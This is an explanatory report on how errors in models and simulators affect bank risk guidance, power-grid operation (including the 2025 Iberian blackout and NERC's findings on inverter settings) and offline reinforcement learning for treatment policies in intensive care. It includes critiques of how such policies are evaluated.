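US bank supervisors have long treated model error as a risk in its own right. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is the covering letter from the Federal Reserve, which issued the guidance jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

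The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines model risk as the potential for models, including decisions based on their output, to have adverse financial consequences. It suggests testing models on data from outside the sample and from other periods, and comparing alternative assumptions. It says banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank can't wait, it should pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. Once the model is in use, the bank should compare its output with real outcomes and keep monitoring it as markets and customers change.

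The guidance states that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that models sharing assumptions or data may fail together. It doesn't call for a worst-case bound on losses, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on unsafe practices or violations of the law.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Its principles do apply to other kinds of AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that forecasts prices. It is less clear whether they apply to a trading program trained by reinforcement learning, because such a program chooses its own trades and the guidance doesn't define "agentic". In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, the agencies said they would soon request information on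 banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

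## Power grids: when plant models do not match the plants

Operators cannot black out a working grid to test it, so they decide what is safe using simulations that model thousands of power plants. In North America and Spain, many plants have responded to disturbances differently from what planners expected. No learned controller caused these events, but they show the error that a controller trained on such models would inherit.

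### How operators use simulation

Most operators follow a rule called *N-1*, which requires the grid to keep working after it suddenly loses any one component, such as a line or a generator. Engineers test this by removing each component in turn from a simulated grid and calculating the new flows and voltages. They do this when a new plant applies to connect, when they plan the next day, and during the day. Control-room tools typically repeat the calculation every 5 or 10 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from EPRI, a US electricity research institute. EPRI adds that planning studies depend on accurate models, and that operators who switch equipment in quick succession can make further changes before their tools have recalculated.

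Some studies also cover the seconds after a fault, so they need to describe how each plant reacts. In a coal, gas or hydroelectric plant, much of the reaction comes from a heavy rotor that spins in step with the grid, and engineers have studied its physics for a century. Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, which an electronic *inverter* converts to alternating current. Most wind turbines also feed the grid through such electronics.

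An inverter's software largely determines how it responds to a fault. Two plants with identical hardware can therefore behave quite differently if their settings differ, and a software update can change how a plant behaves. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) argues that engineers understand single inverters well, but do not yet understand the combined effect of thousands of them on one grid.

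### The North American findings

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) oversees the reliability of the continent's transmission grids. NERC (2025) analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output by a total of nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of them between 2020 and 2024. On average, each disturbance removed about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. *Essential Actions to Industry* (2025), an alert NERC issued that May, reported that planning studies had not predicted the major events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards.

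NERC also asked plant owners for the settings installed in the field and, for 150 plants, compared them with the settings in planners' shared model of the whole interconnected grid. Most of the settings it checked concern frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when there is a surplus.

| Setting | What it determines | Field setting matches grid-wide model |
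|---|---|---|
| Frequency-response switch | Whether the plant reacts to frequency at all | 87% |
| Down droop gain | How much it cuts power when frequency is high | 30% |
| Up droop gain | How much it adds power when frequency is low | 46% |
| Low-frequency deadband | How far frequency must fall before it reacts | 35% |
| High-frequency deadband | How far frequency must rise before it reacts | 33% |
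| Low-voltage threshold | Voltage below which it enters a special fault mode | 27% |
| High-voltage threshold | Voltage above which it enters that mode | 37% |

Suppose a large factory disconnects and the grid frequency rises from 60 to 60.136 hertz. A 100-megawatt plant with a deadband of 0.036 hertz responds only to the last 0.1 hertz of the rise, which is 1/600 of the normal frequency. With a droop gain of 20, the plant cuts its output by 20/600 of its capacity, or 3.3 megawatts. With a gain of 10, it cuts only 1.7 megawatts, and with a deadband of 0.2 hertz, it does not respond at all. If a planner's model has the switch right but the other two settings wrong, the planner knows that the plant is supposed to help, but not when or by how much.

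The percentages don't measure the size of the mismatches, so some may be harmless. Some may also be errors in the forms, since many owners couldn't find their own settings and relied on manufacturers or consultants for the answers. NERC is still confident that the mismatches show a significant breakdown in how well the models represent the plants. Errors in the forms would also be a concern, because they would mean the owners don't have a reliable record of how their plants are set up.

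Comparing one set of model data with another would have missed much of the problem. For the two voltage thresholds, the model data that owners typed in matched their model files in 93 and 95 per cent of cases, but the field settings matched those files in only 38 and 52 per cent.

This error is closer to misspecification than to sampling error, because nobody estimated these settings from a sample. More years of operating records won't correct the settings unless someone compares the model with the plant. The errors also may not average out across plants. Five manufacturers supplied 83 per cent of the reported capacity, so one unexpected feature in one manufacturer's software could affect many plants in the same second.

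Owners had also made about two-thirds of the protection settings tighter than the inverters required. Protection disconnects a plant when voltage or frequency leaves a permitted range. Some margin may be needed to keep equipment and staff safe, but a plant with tight settings can disconnect during a disturbance its hardware could have withstood.

NERC issued the May 2025 alert at Level 3, which it uses for actions it considers essential. It urged grid companies to publish detailed performance requirements, check models against measured responses, and review the plants already running. Owners were to confirm that what they had installed matched what engineers had studied, and to track software updates, which can unintentionally reset a plant's controls to factory defaults.

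Companies had to report their progress by 18 August 2025, but NERC can't penalise them for ignoring the recommended actions. NERC had already found that owners weren't following its earlier voluntary advice. It promised to send the US energy regulator an anonymised summary of the replies.

### Ninety seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout affected 55 million people, according to Bialek. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A 49-member panel led by experts from Austria and Hungary investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

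Voltage depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the coils and capacitors connected to it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines also tend to raise the voltage. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so a region with high voltage needs nearby equipment that can absorb it.

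Half an hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to oscillate. The first episode, at 12:03, lasted about five minutes, and Bialek attributes it to the controls of a renewable plant that the investigators didn't name. The second came at 12:19 and involved generators as far away as eastern Europe. The operator, Red Eléctrica, calmed the oscillations by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports to France and disconnecting some *reactors*, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures also raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range.

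From 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute. The lines then carried less power, so the voltage rose further. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. Another 727 megawatts disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 a second later. Each loss reduced both the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. An automatic defence system then cut off customers to balance the lost generation, which raised the voltage still more. The investigators concluded that blocking this system would not have prevented the collapse. By 12:33:24, the grids of Spain and Portugal had separated from the rest of Europe's.

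The panel identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem. Early commentary had blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning rotors. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe.

### What the plan assumed

The grid operator Red Eléctrica explained in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that it had planned the day as usual, "always assuming" that every plant met its legal obligations. In practice, plants fell short of those obligations in several ways.

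Spain relied on conventional plants to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. It had ten available, fewer than normal. According to Bialek, several absorbed less than 75 per cent of the reactive power the operator had requested. The rules didn't specify how quickly a plant had to respond, and plants that fell short faced no penalty.

Renewable plants ran at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. When they cut their output, they also absorbed less, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. The regulations prescribed this. Renewable trade associations pointed out in a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025) that the law had not allowed their plants to take part in voltage control. Portugal did use renewable plants for voltage control, and had no voltage problems until Spain's failure reached it.

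Plants also disconnected too early. The transmission voltage in Spain was below the 435-kilovolt limit until 12:33:18, but more than 2,000 megawatts of generation had already disconnected by then. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Disconnecting early was more justified for some plants, which connect through shared substations owned by third parties. EPRI notes that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side of these substations caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where the protection acted. A simulation that checked only the main grid's voltage would have shown these plants as safe.

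Small generators were even harder to observe. In the minute before the first large loss, the net demand of the local distribution grids rose by about 317 megawatts. Part of the rise came from rooftop solar systems and other small units switching off, and part from appliances drawing more power at a higher voltage. Meters at the edge of the transmission grid record only the sum of these changes. The investigators had to estimate the losses of units below one megawatt using data that, according to pv magazine, two inverter manufacturers supplied voluntarily. Gaps in the data left the cause of some disconnections unknown.

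### The dispute over responsibility

Red Eléctrica's operations director, Concha Sánchez, blamed the plants, saying there would have been no blackout if the producers responsible for voltage had done their duty. Aelec, an association whose members include the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, replied that voltage control was the operator's job and that its members' plants had met the requirements (Spain in English reports both statements). A year later, Aelec's president, Marina Serrano, accused Red Eléctrica of running the grid on the day of the blackout with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)).

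EPRI's review supports part of the generators' case, though Iberdrola and Endesa paid for it. It found that Spain's grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before that day, and that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled was the lowest recorded in 2025. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Operators also switched equipment manually more than a hundred times that morning. If voltages had been exceeding their limits for years, the assumption that every plant would perform as required needed checking, regardless of who was at fault when one didn't.

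The ENTSO-E panel found faults on both sides and declined to assign liability. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, opened cases against Red Eléctrica and the power companies in April 2026. By early December it had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Three cases involve alleged "very serious" breaches, including one against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and one against Iberdrola. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

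### Planning for plants that fall short

A planner who doubted that the plants would perform as promised could have scheduled more of them. If each plant delivers only three-quarters of its promised absorption, it takes 14 similar plants to provide what ten should have. The extra plants would also have to be in the right places, and few of Spain's conventional plants were running in the south-west, where most of the renewable plants were. Running extra gas plants costs money and helps only when other plants underperform.

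A controller trained in a simulator would have had no reason to keep that reserve. If the simulated plants always absorb what they should, an eleventh plant adds cost and no reward, so training favours a policy that uses as few plants as the simulator allows. Human planners can make the same mistake, but they can also learn from past incidents that the plants are unreliable. A learned policy accounts for that unreliability only if the simulator or the training data includes it.

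More cautious scheduling that allowed for weak voltage support but trusted the protection settings would still not have accounted for plants disconnecting below the legal limit. Switching reactors on automatically might have done more. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's reactors was connected, and staff couldn't connect the rest in time because they had to do it manually. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. Such a switch needs a voltage reading but no accurate model of every plant, so it is a serious alternative to robust planning.

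Another approach is to check in advance whether one disconnection would set off others. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) presents a method that looks for events that would push the voltage at other plants past the settings of their protective relays. In simulations that included a 2,000-node grid with the blackout's mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time, and no plant it declared safe disconnected within that time. These results are strong, but they assume the analyst knows the relay settings. If a plant's real setting is lower than the one on file, as it may have been for many plants in Spain, the method can declare the plant safe when it isn't.

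### Learned controllers on the grid

The best-known tests of learned grid control are the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, which the French transmission operator RTE started in 2019. Each entrant submits a controller for a simulated grid. At every five-minute step, the controller can reconnect lines, rearrange the connections inside substations or change generator output. Lines that stay overloaded disconnect, and a run ends early if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

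*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which tested two kinds of change. In the robustness track, an opponent disconnected lines without warning. In the adaptability track, controllers had to cope with shares of renewable energy they hadn't trained on. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both, with about 59 points for robustness and 26 for adaptability, on a scale where doing nothing scored 0 and the maximum was 100. Even this winning entry was far from reliable in the adaptability track, though its lower score there doesn't measure the effect of the new energy mix alone, because that track also used a larger grid.

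Baidu's controller used a neural network to propose a short list of actions, then tried them in the simulator before choosing one. This check is valuable when the simulator is accurate. The simulator was nearly always accurate in the contest, apart from forecast errors, because the organisers scored the controllers on the same grid model. The contest therefore tested how well controllers handle faults and unfamiliar weather, but not how they perform when plants differ from their models.

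The contest simulator also calculates a steady state for each five-minute step. Spain's grid went from its first unexplained losses to complete collapse in less than 90 seconds. Droop gains, deadbands and relay delays act on that shorter timescale, so a controller could do very well in the contest without encountering the errors that NERC found.

Later work has made the tests more demanding. *RL2Grid*, a 2025 benchmark by Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, builds on RTE's simulator and adds safety constraints and rules of thumb from grid operators. After testing standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on it, they concluded that controlling real grids requires new methods.

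*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020), by Diao, Shi and colleagues, describes a prototype learned controller installed in a control room at the grid company of Jiangsu province in China. The prototype exchanged data with the company's control system every five minutes and proposed settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce energy losses. The numerical tests used snapshots of the real grid, which are better evidence than an invented network. But a simulation calculated the effect of each proposed action, so the tests couldn't show whether a plant would have responded differently from its model.

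## Health care: treatment policies learned from past records

Unlike grid planners, who can test a decision in a simulation, intensive-care doctors have no accurate simulator of how a patient will respond to several days of drug doses, and they can't try untested dosing rules on patients. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning to fit treatment policies to the records of past patients. They then use similar records to estimate how well the new policy would have done, and an error in that estimate can hide an error in the policy.

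### From records to a policy

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) set up the problem in a typical way in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They use records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston, and split each stay into four-hour steps. The state summarises 47 features, including vital signs and test results, and the action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The only reward comes at the end, and it is positive if the patient survives and negative if not.

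To keep the number of states manageable, the researchers grouped similar sets of measurements into clusters. When they repeated the grouping into 100 clusters from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. Every run used the same patients and algorithm, which means that many of the recommended treatments depended on an arbitrary choice of starting point.

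The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. The records didn't show what happens to them without treatment, so the algorithm rated a rarely tried option above treatments with known poor results. A doctor would probably spot this mistake at once, but a standard statistical evaluation can miss it.

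### Judging a policy that no doctor has followed

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records that another policy produced. One common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. Let π_b(a|s) be the probability that the doctors choose action a in state s, and π_e(a|s) the same probability for the new policy. Patient i's weight is the product of the ratios over all decisions in that patient's stay, and the estimated value of the policy is a weighted average of the patients' outcomes R_i:

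$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \widehat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time the doctors choose a different one. Suppose the doctors choose the recommended treatment 80 per cent of the time. The chance that they do so 20 times in a row is 0.8^20, or about 1.2 per cent. In a cohort of 3,855 patients, about 44 histories would match throughout, and the rest would contribute nothing to the estimate. With five decisions instead of 20, about a third of the histories would match.

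The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted patients who would be as informative as the weighted ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of 44 matching histories is 44 if they all have equal weight, but only about 2 if one has a hundred times the weight of each of the others.

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the effective sample size for a sepsis policy in a cohort of 3,855 patients was "only a few dozen". Even 44 patients would give an imprecise estimate of mortality. At the death rate of about 21 per cent in the 2018 study, the 95 per cent margin of error for 44 patients is about 12 percentage points either way.

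*Fitted Q-evaluation* does not need matching histories. Like Q-learning, it estimates the long-run reward for each state and action from the logged steps, but it uses the new policy's choice in the next state instead of the best action. Every record contributes, so the estimates vary less. But when the new policy chooses actions that doctors rarely took, the method has to extrapolate.

Evaluating a policy on the model that produced it has a similar weakness. In the 2018 study, the fitted model estimated the value of its own best policy at about 70. Survival was worth 100 at the end of a stay, or about 50 after discounting over a stay of average length. The model therefore predicted that the policy would save every patient and halve their time in intensive care.

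### The AI Clinician

The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They sorted the records of 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III into 750 clusters, counted the transitions between them, and solved the resulting Markov decision process. They built 500 versions with different clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit. Picking the best of 500 tends to overstate how good it is (the optimiser's curse), but they tested the chosen policy on a separate database of 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals.

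Importance sampling gave a median value of 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival. If discounting is ignored, mortality would be about 8 per cent under the learned policy and 22 per cent under the doctors. That would be a very large improvement, since Komorowski and colleagues noted that new treatments had failed to reduce mortality from the condition for more than a decade. They concluded that the learned policy's value was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians", but they also called for clinical trials. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors used them 17 per cent of the time.

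They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the recommended ones. This is weaker support than it seems, because the sickest patients may need the largest and most variable doses, which would put them far from almost any recommendation.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that for most of the 500 versions, the same evaluation also scored a policy of giving no drugs above the doctors. An evaluation that ranks no treatment for sepsis above the doctors' treatment is poor evidence for the AI Clinician. They blamed importance sampling. Patients who die despite intensive treatment count against the doctors, but they get almost no weight in the evaluation of a policy that would have treated them differently. With enough data and every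 relevant variable recorded, similar patients who did receive the recommended treatment would offset those deaths, but neither condition was likely to hold here.

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, so the record may show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure. When they rebuilt the method with 5,366 patients, their policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. That example is weaker evidence about the original method, because they used hourly steps, sicker patients and their own code.

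*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) used code released by Komorowski's group to look for recommendations that differed sharply from normal practice. For one patient state, doctors most often gave very little fluid and no vasopressor, but the policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid over four hours and a vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination for only six patients, all of whom survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual care, 148 survived.

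The counted model therefore rated the rare treatment higher. But if those six patients had the same 92 per cent chance of survival as the others, all six would survive 60 per cent of the time. Six survivors out of six are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a mortality of up to 39 per cent. The original method excluded actions taken fewer than five times in a state, but that limit was too low to prevent this.

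Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely taken the recommended action. Each state had, on average, 6 observations of that action and 155 of the usual one. Usual care involved no vasopressors in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended them in 87. Ji and colleagues suggest that the policy's tendency to recommend high doses may be linked to these small samples.

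They found other errors that more data of the same kind would not fix. About 53 per cent of simulated recoveries ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 5 per cent of real ones. This was partly because the method cut off long stays after 20 steps and treated them as discharges. Another patient had died of lung cancer and pneumonia, but survived in all five simulations from the same starting state, which did not include the cancer.

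In *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the developers of the AI Clinician explained their work further after outside researchers had reviewed it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* measured how the system's advice changed doctors' prescriptions in 24 patient scenarios. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards to check its recommendations against. Neither of the last two studies used the system to treat patients.

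### Three patients out of 2,531

Small effective samples remain a problem. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a policy to prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care, by setting the dose of a sedative every six hours. The reward was 1 for a stay without delirium and −1 for delirium. The effective sample size was 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions in Seoul, and 8 out of 274 in Salzburg.

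| Hospital and method | Doctors' value | Learned policy's value (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.05 | 0.39 (0.36 to 0.42) |
| Seoul, importance sampling | 0.28 | −0.48 (−3.20 to 1.22) |
| Salzburg, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.44 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.24) |
| Salzburg, importance sampling | −0.25 | 0.92 (0.01 to 2.67) |

In Seoul, the learned policy scores better than the doctors under one method and worse under the other. In Salzburg it scores better under both, but the interval from importance sampling extends to 2.67, even though the maximum possible under the reward rule is 1.

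Fitted Q-evaluation can be checked by using it to estimate the value of the doctors' own policy. Importance sampling gives every patient the same weight when it evaluates that policy, so its estimate is the average recorded outcome. For Seoul that average is 0.28, which is consistent with two-thirds of the patients having no delirium. Fitted Q-evaluation gives −0.05, an error of 0.33, compared with a total claimed gain of 0.44. Its narrow intervals greatly understate its error. Lee and colleagues describe the effective sample sizes as "too small to evaluate our policy with reasonable certainty".

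*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that when a policy a neural network had learned from past treatment was evaluated on 500 patients, a single patient's history carried almost all the weight. The effective sample size was 1, no better than that of a policy that chose at random.

### When doctors know more than the record

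Both evaluation methods assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. A variable that influences both is a *confounder*. If the analysis leaves it out, a good treatment can look harmful. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and that the doctors can see this but the record doesn't show it:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Mortality with the drug | Mortality without it |
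|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Mildly ill | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The drug helps both groups. Mortality would be 17.5 per cent if everyone received it and 25 per cent if no one did. But four-fifths of the treated patients are severely ill, so recorded mortality is 25 per cent with the drug and 16 per cent without it, and a policy learned from this record would withhold the drug.

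A set of plausible models that allows only for sampling error gives no protection here. With 10,000 treated patients, the 95 per cent interval for mortality with the drug runs from about 24.2 to 25.8 per cent, far from the true 17.5. With only 100 treated patients, it runs from 16.5 to 33.5 per cent and includes the true value only by chance. More data doesn't help, as with other kinds of misspecification. The designer has to widen the set to cover the error, but can't determine from the records how much to widen it.

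One way is to assume the worst about everything the records don't show. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, derive a lower limit on an action's value that holds whatever the hidden confounder is. For the share of cases in which the recorded decision-maker took the action, they use the observed results. For the rest, they assume the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state.

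In the example, doctors gave the drug to half the patients, of whom 25 per cent died. Assuming that all the untreated patients would have died on the drug gives an upper limit on mortality of 62.5 per cent. The same calculation without the drug gives 58 per cent. Both limits are valid, since the true figures are 17.5 and 25 per cent. But a planner that minimises the worst case would withhold the drug, even though it works. Li and colleagues' algorithm beat standard Q-learning on twelve Atari games with confounded data, but they didn't test it on patients. Tightening these limits requires medical knowledge about how strong a hidden factor could be.

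### A gain that disappeared in stroke treatment

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how this can happen in a large dataset even when the record includes severity. The data cover 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chooses among six options, mostly combinations of statins and drugs that prevent blood clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. Rhee tried five families of offline learning algorithms and 14 reward designs, most of which used the patient's disability after three months.

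When Rhee compared the five families on a common reward, none beat the doctors. But conservative Q-learning, a cautious version of the standard algorithm, appeared to beat them with some rewards. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated its advantage over the doctors at 0.0069. Adding a penalty for patients who got worse in the first few days raised the estimate to 0.0101, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.006 to 0.014 and a p-value of 0.0002. The result passed a standard check of how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain it away.

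The gain was tiny, since the smallest difference that matters to patients is about 0.167 on this scale, though a reader might still have taken it as statistical proof that the policy was better. Rhee suspected that the reward mainly measured how ill patients were on arrival. To test this, he or she trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage fell by 75 per cent to 0.0025, which is well outside the first interval. The new interval ran from −0.002 to 0.007.

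Subtracting such a prediction lowers the reward for every treatment for a given patient by the same amount, so an exact evaluation would have found the same advantage before and after. The drop suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had counted differences in severity as part of the policy's advantage. Some of the drop may have come from the corrected reward also leaving out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for little or no disability. A comparison based on disability after one year is more convincing because it had no such terms, and there the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

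Rhee also checked the result without reinforcement learning by fitting separate outcome models for different treatments and comparing their predictions. After the same correction, the estimated benefit shrank by 75 per cent in the full cohort and by 90 per cent among the 9,900 patients for whom all the compared treatments were realistic options.

Importance sampling could not have settled the question, because the effective sample size was 0.21 per cent of the cohort. The learning algorithms' estimates of their own policies' values were even worse, at 5 to 131 times the fitted Q-evaluation estimates across about 450 training runs.

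The study gives strong reason for caution about evaluation, but weaker evidence about what offline learning can achieve. Rhee applied the full correction to only one algorithm, and estimates that the correction could have removed up to 27 per cent of any real benefit. The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, so there was little to improve. Nearly all the recorded information stayed the same between the two decisions, which left little for a sequential method to use.

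### Policies that stay close to practice

Recent studies try to prevent overestimation by making the learning algorithm give unfamiliar treatments lower estimated values. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty during training that lowers the estimated value of all actions and raises it again for those the doctors took. An action that is rare in the records therefore needs strong evidence to be chosen. The dexmedetomidine study used this method, but its policy still differed so much from the doctors' that only about three admissions counted in the evaluation.

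Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied pessimistic training to steroid doses for 3,070 patients. Fitted Q-evaluation gave their policy a value of 1.94 and the doctors 1.84. These scores don't fit the reward described in the paper, which is 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus, in one variant, up to 0.15 a day for at most seven days. Since 38.6 per cent of the patients died, the doctors' true average could not have exceeded about 1.3, even with the daily rewards. Pessimistic training is little help if the evaluation then overestimates the policy's value.

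In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) kept their policy much closer to existing practice. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid from the body, and the policy decides once a day whether to give one to a patient who is short of breath. The researchers barred actions that doctors rarely took, penalised uncertain parts of the model, and had the policy defer to the doctors wherever the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome.

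The final policy deferred in 36 of its 60 states, recommended the doctors' majority choice in another 22, and departed from usual care in only two. The effective sample size was 3,168 out of 6,805 hospital stays, much better than three out of 2,531. The short histories, with at most eight days of yes-or-no decisions, also helped. When the researchers removed the deferral rule, no policy reached an effective sample size of even a tenth of the validation data, so the two pessimistic methods were not enough by themselves.

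This policy's estimated benefit is modest. Mortality falls from 6.2 to 5.7 per cent, and the interval for the difference just includes zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through the two unusual states, the estimated fall was larger, from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent. Doctors gave diuretics in those states only about a third of the time. The patients were older than average and had mild kidney problems, so doctors may have chosen those who could tolerate the drug, using signs that the record doesn't contain. Keeping the policy close to doctors' usual practice reduces the error from rare actions, but it can't remove that kind of confounding. As Lee, Tang and colleagues say, the policy needs to be tested prospectively, on new patients.

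Gottesman and colleagues had reached a similar view in their 2019 guidelines, where they expected learning from records to be most reliable for refining existing practice. A policy that makes larger changes may bring greater benefits, but past records then provide the least evidence of whether it does.

### Trials with patients

Sepsis policies have made little progress toward such tests. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective, and *From Protocols to Phenotypes* finds that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation. The trial evidence is better for insulin. A glucose sensor shows the effect of a dose within hours, whereas a sepsis policy's only reward can take up to 90 days to arrive.

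*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials. In one, a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and senior specialists set the doses for a comparison group. Over five days, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4 per cent of the time with the system and 73.6 per cent with the specialists. The interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, which was enough to show that the system was not meaningfully worse. The trial tested the system under supervision, and doctors accepted 98.9 per cent of its recommendations.

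Other trials let a controller run an insulin pump directly. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* compares the two treatments in 36 adults with type 1 diabetes, who used each at home for 12 days. The automatic system planned its doses with a model of how glucose responds, and its designers had made it less aggressive than an earlier version. Compared with the sensor-augmented pump, it still raised the time glucose was in range from 61 to 69 per cent and cut the time it was low from 3.5 to 1.6 per cent. The trial didn't include the more aggressive version, so it can't show how much the extra caution reduced the benefit.

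Neural networks have since taken over some of this work. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot trial in which a neural-network controller kept glucose in range 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for an established planner, and used a sixth of the planner's computation. In another trial, six adults spent a week using a network that closely reproduces an existing controller's doses. In a comparison on past data, 99 per cent of the network's small automatic doses were within about 0.03 units of the original's. Engineers could therefore check the network against a controller they already understood before anyone used it, but no such reference exists for a sepsis policy that departs from what doctors do.

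Networks that make new judgements are harder to check. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) tested a network that detects meals from glucose readings and doses insulin for them. It detected 83 per cent of meals, but about one in six of its detections was false, and insulin for a meal nobody ate can cause dangerously low glucose.

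Rodrigues and colleagues found no increase in severe low glucose or other serious harm in the seven trials, but warned that the trials were small and short.

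## Robots, vehicles and aircraft: from simulator to machine

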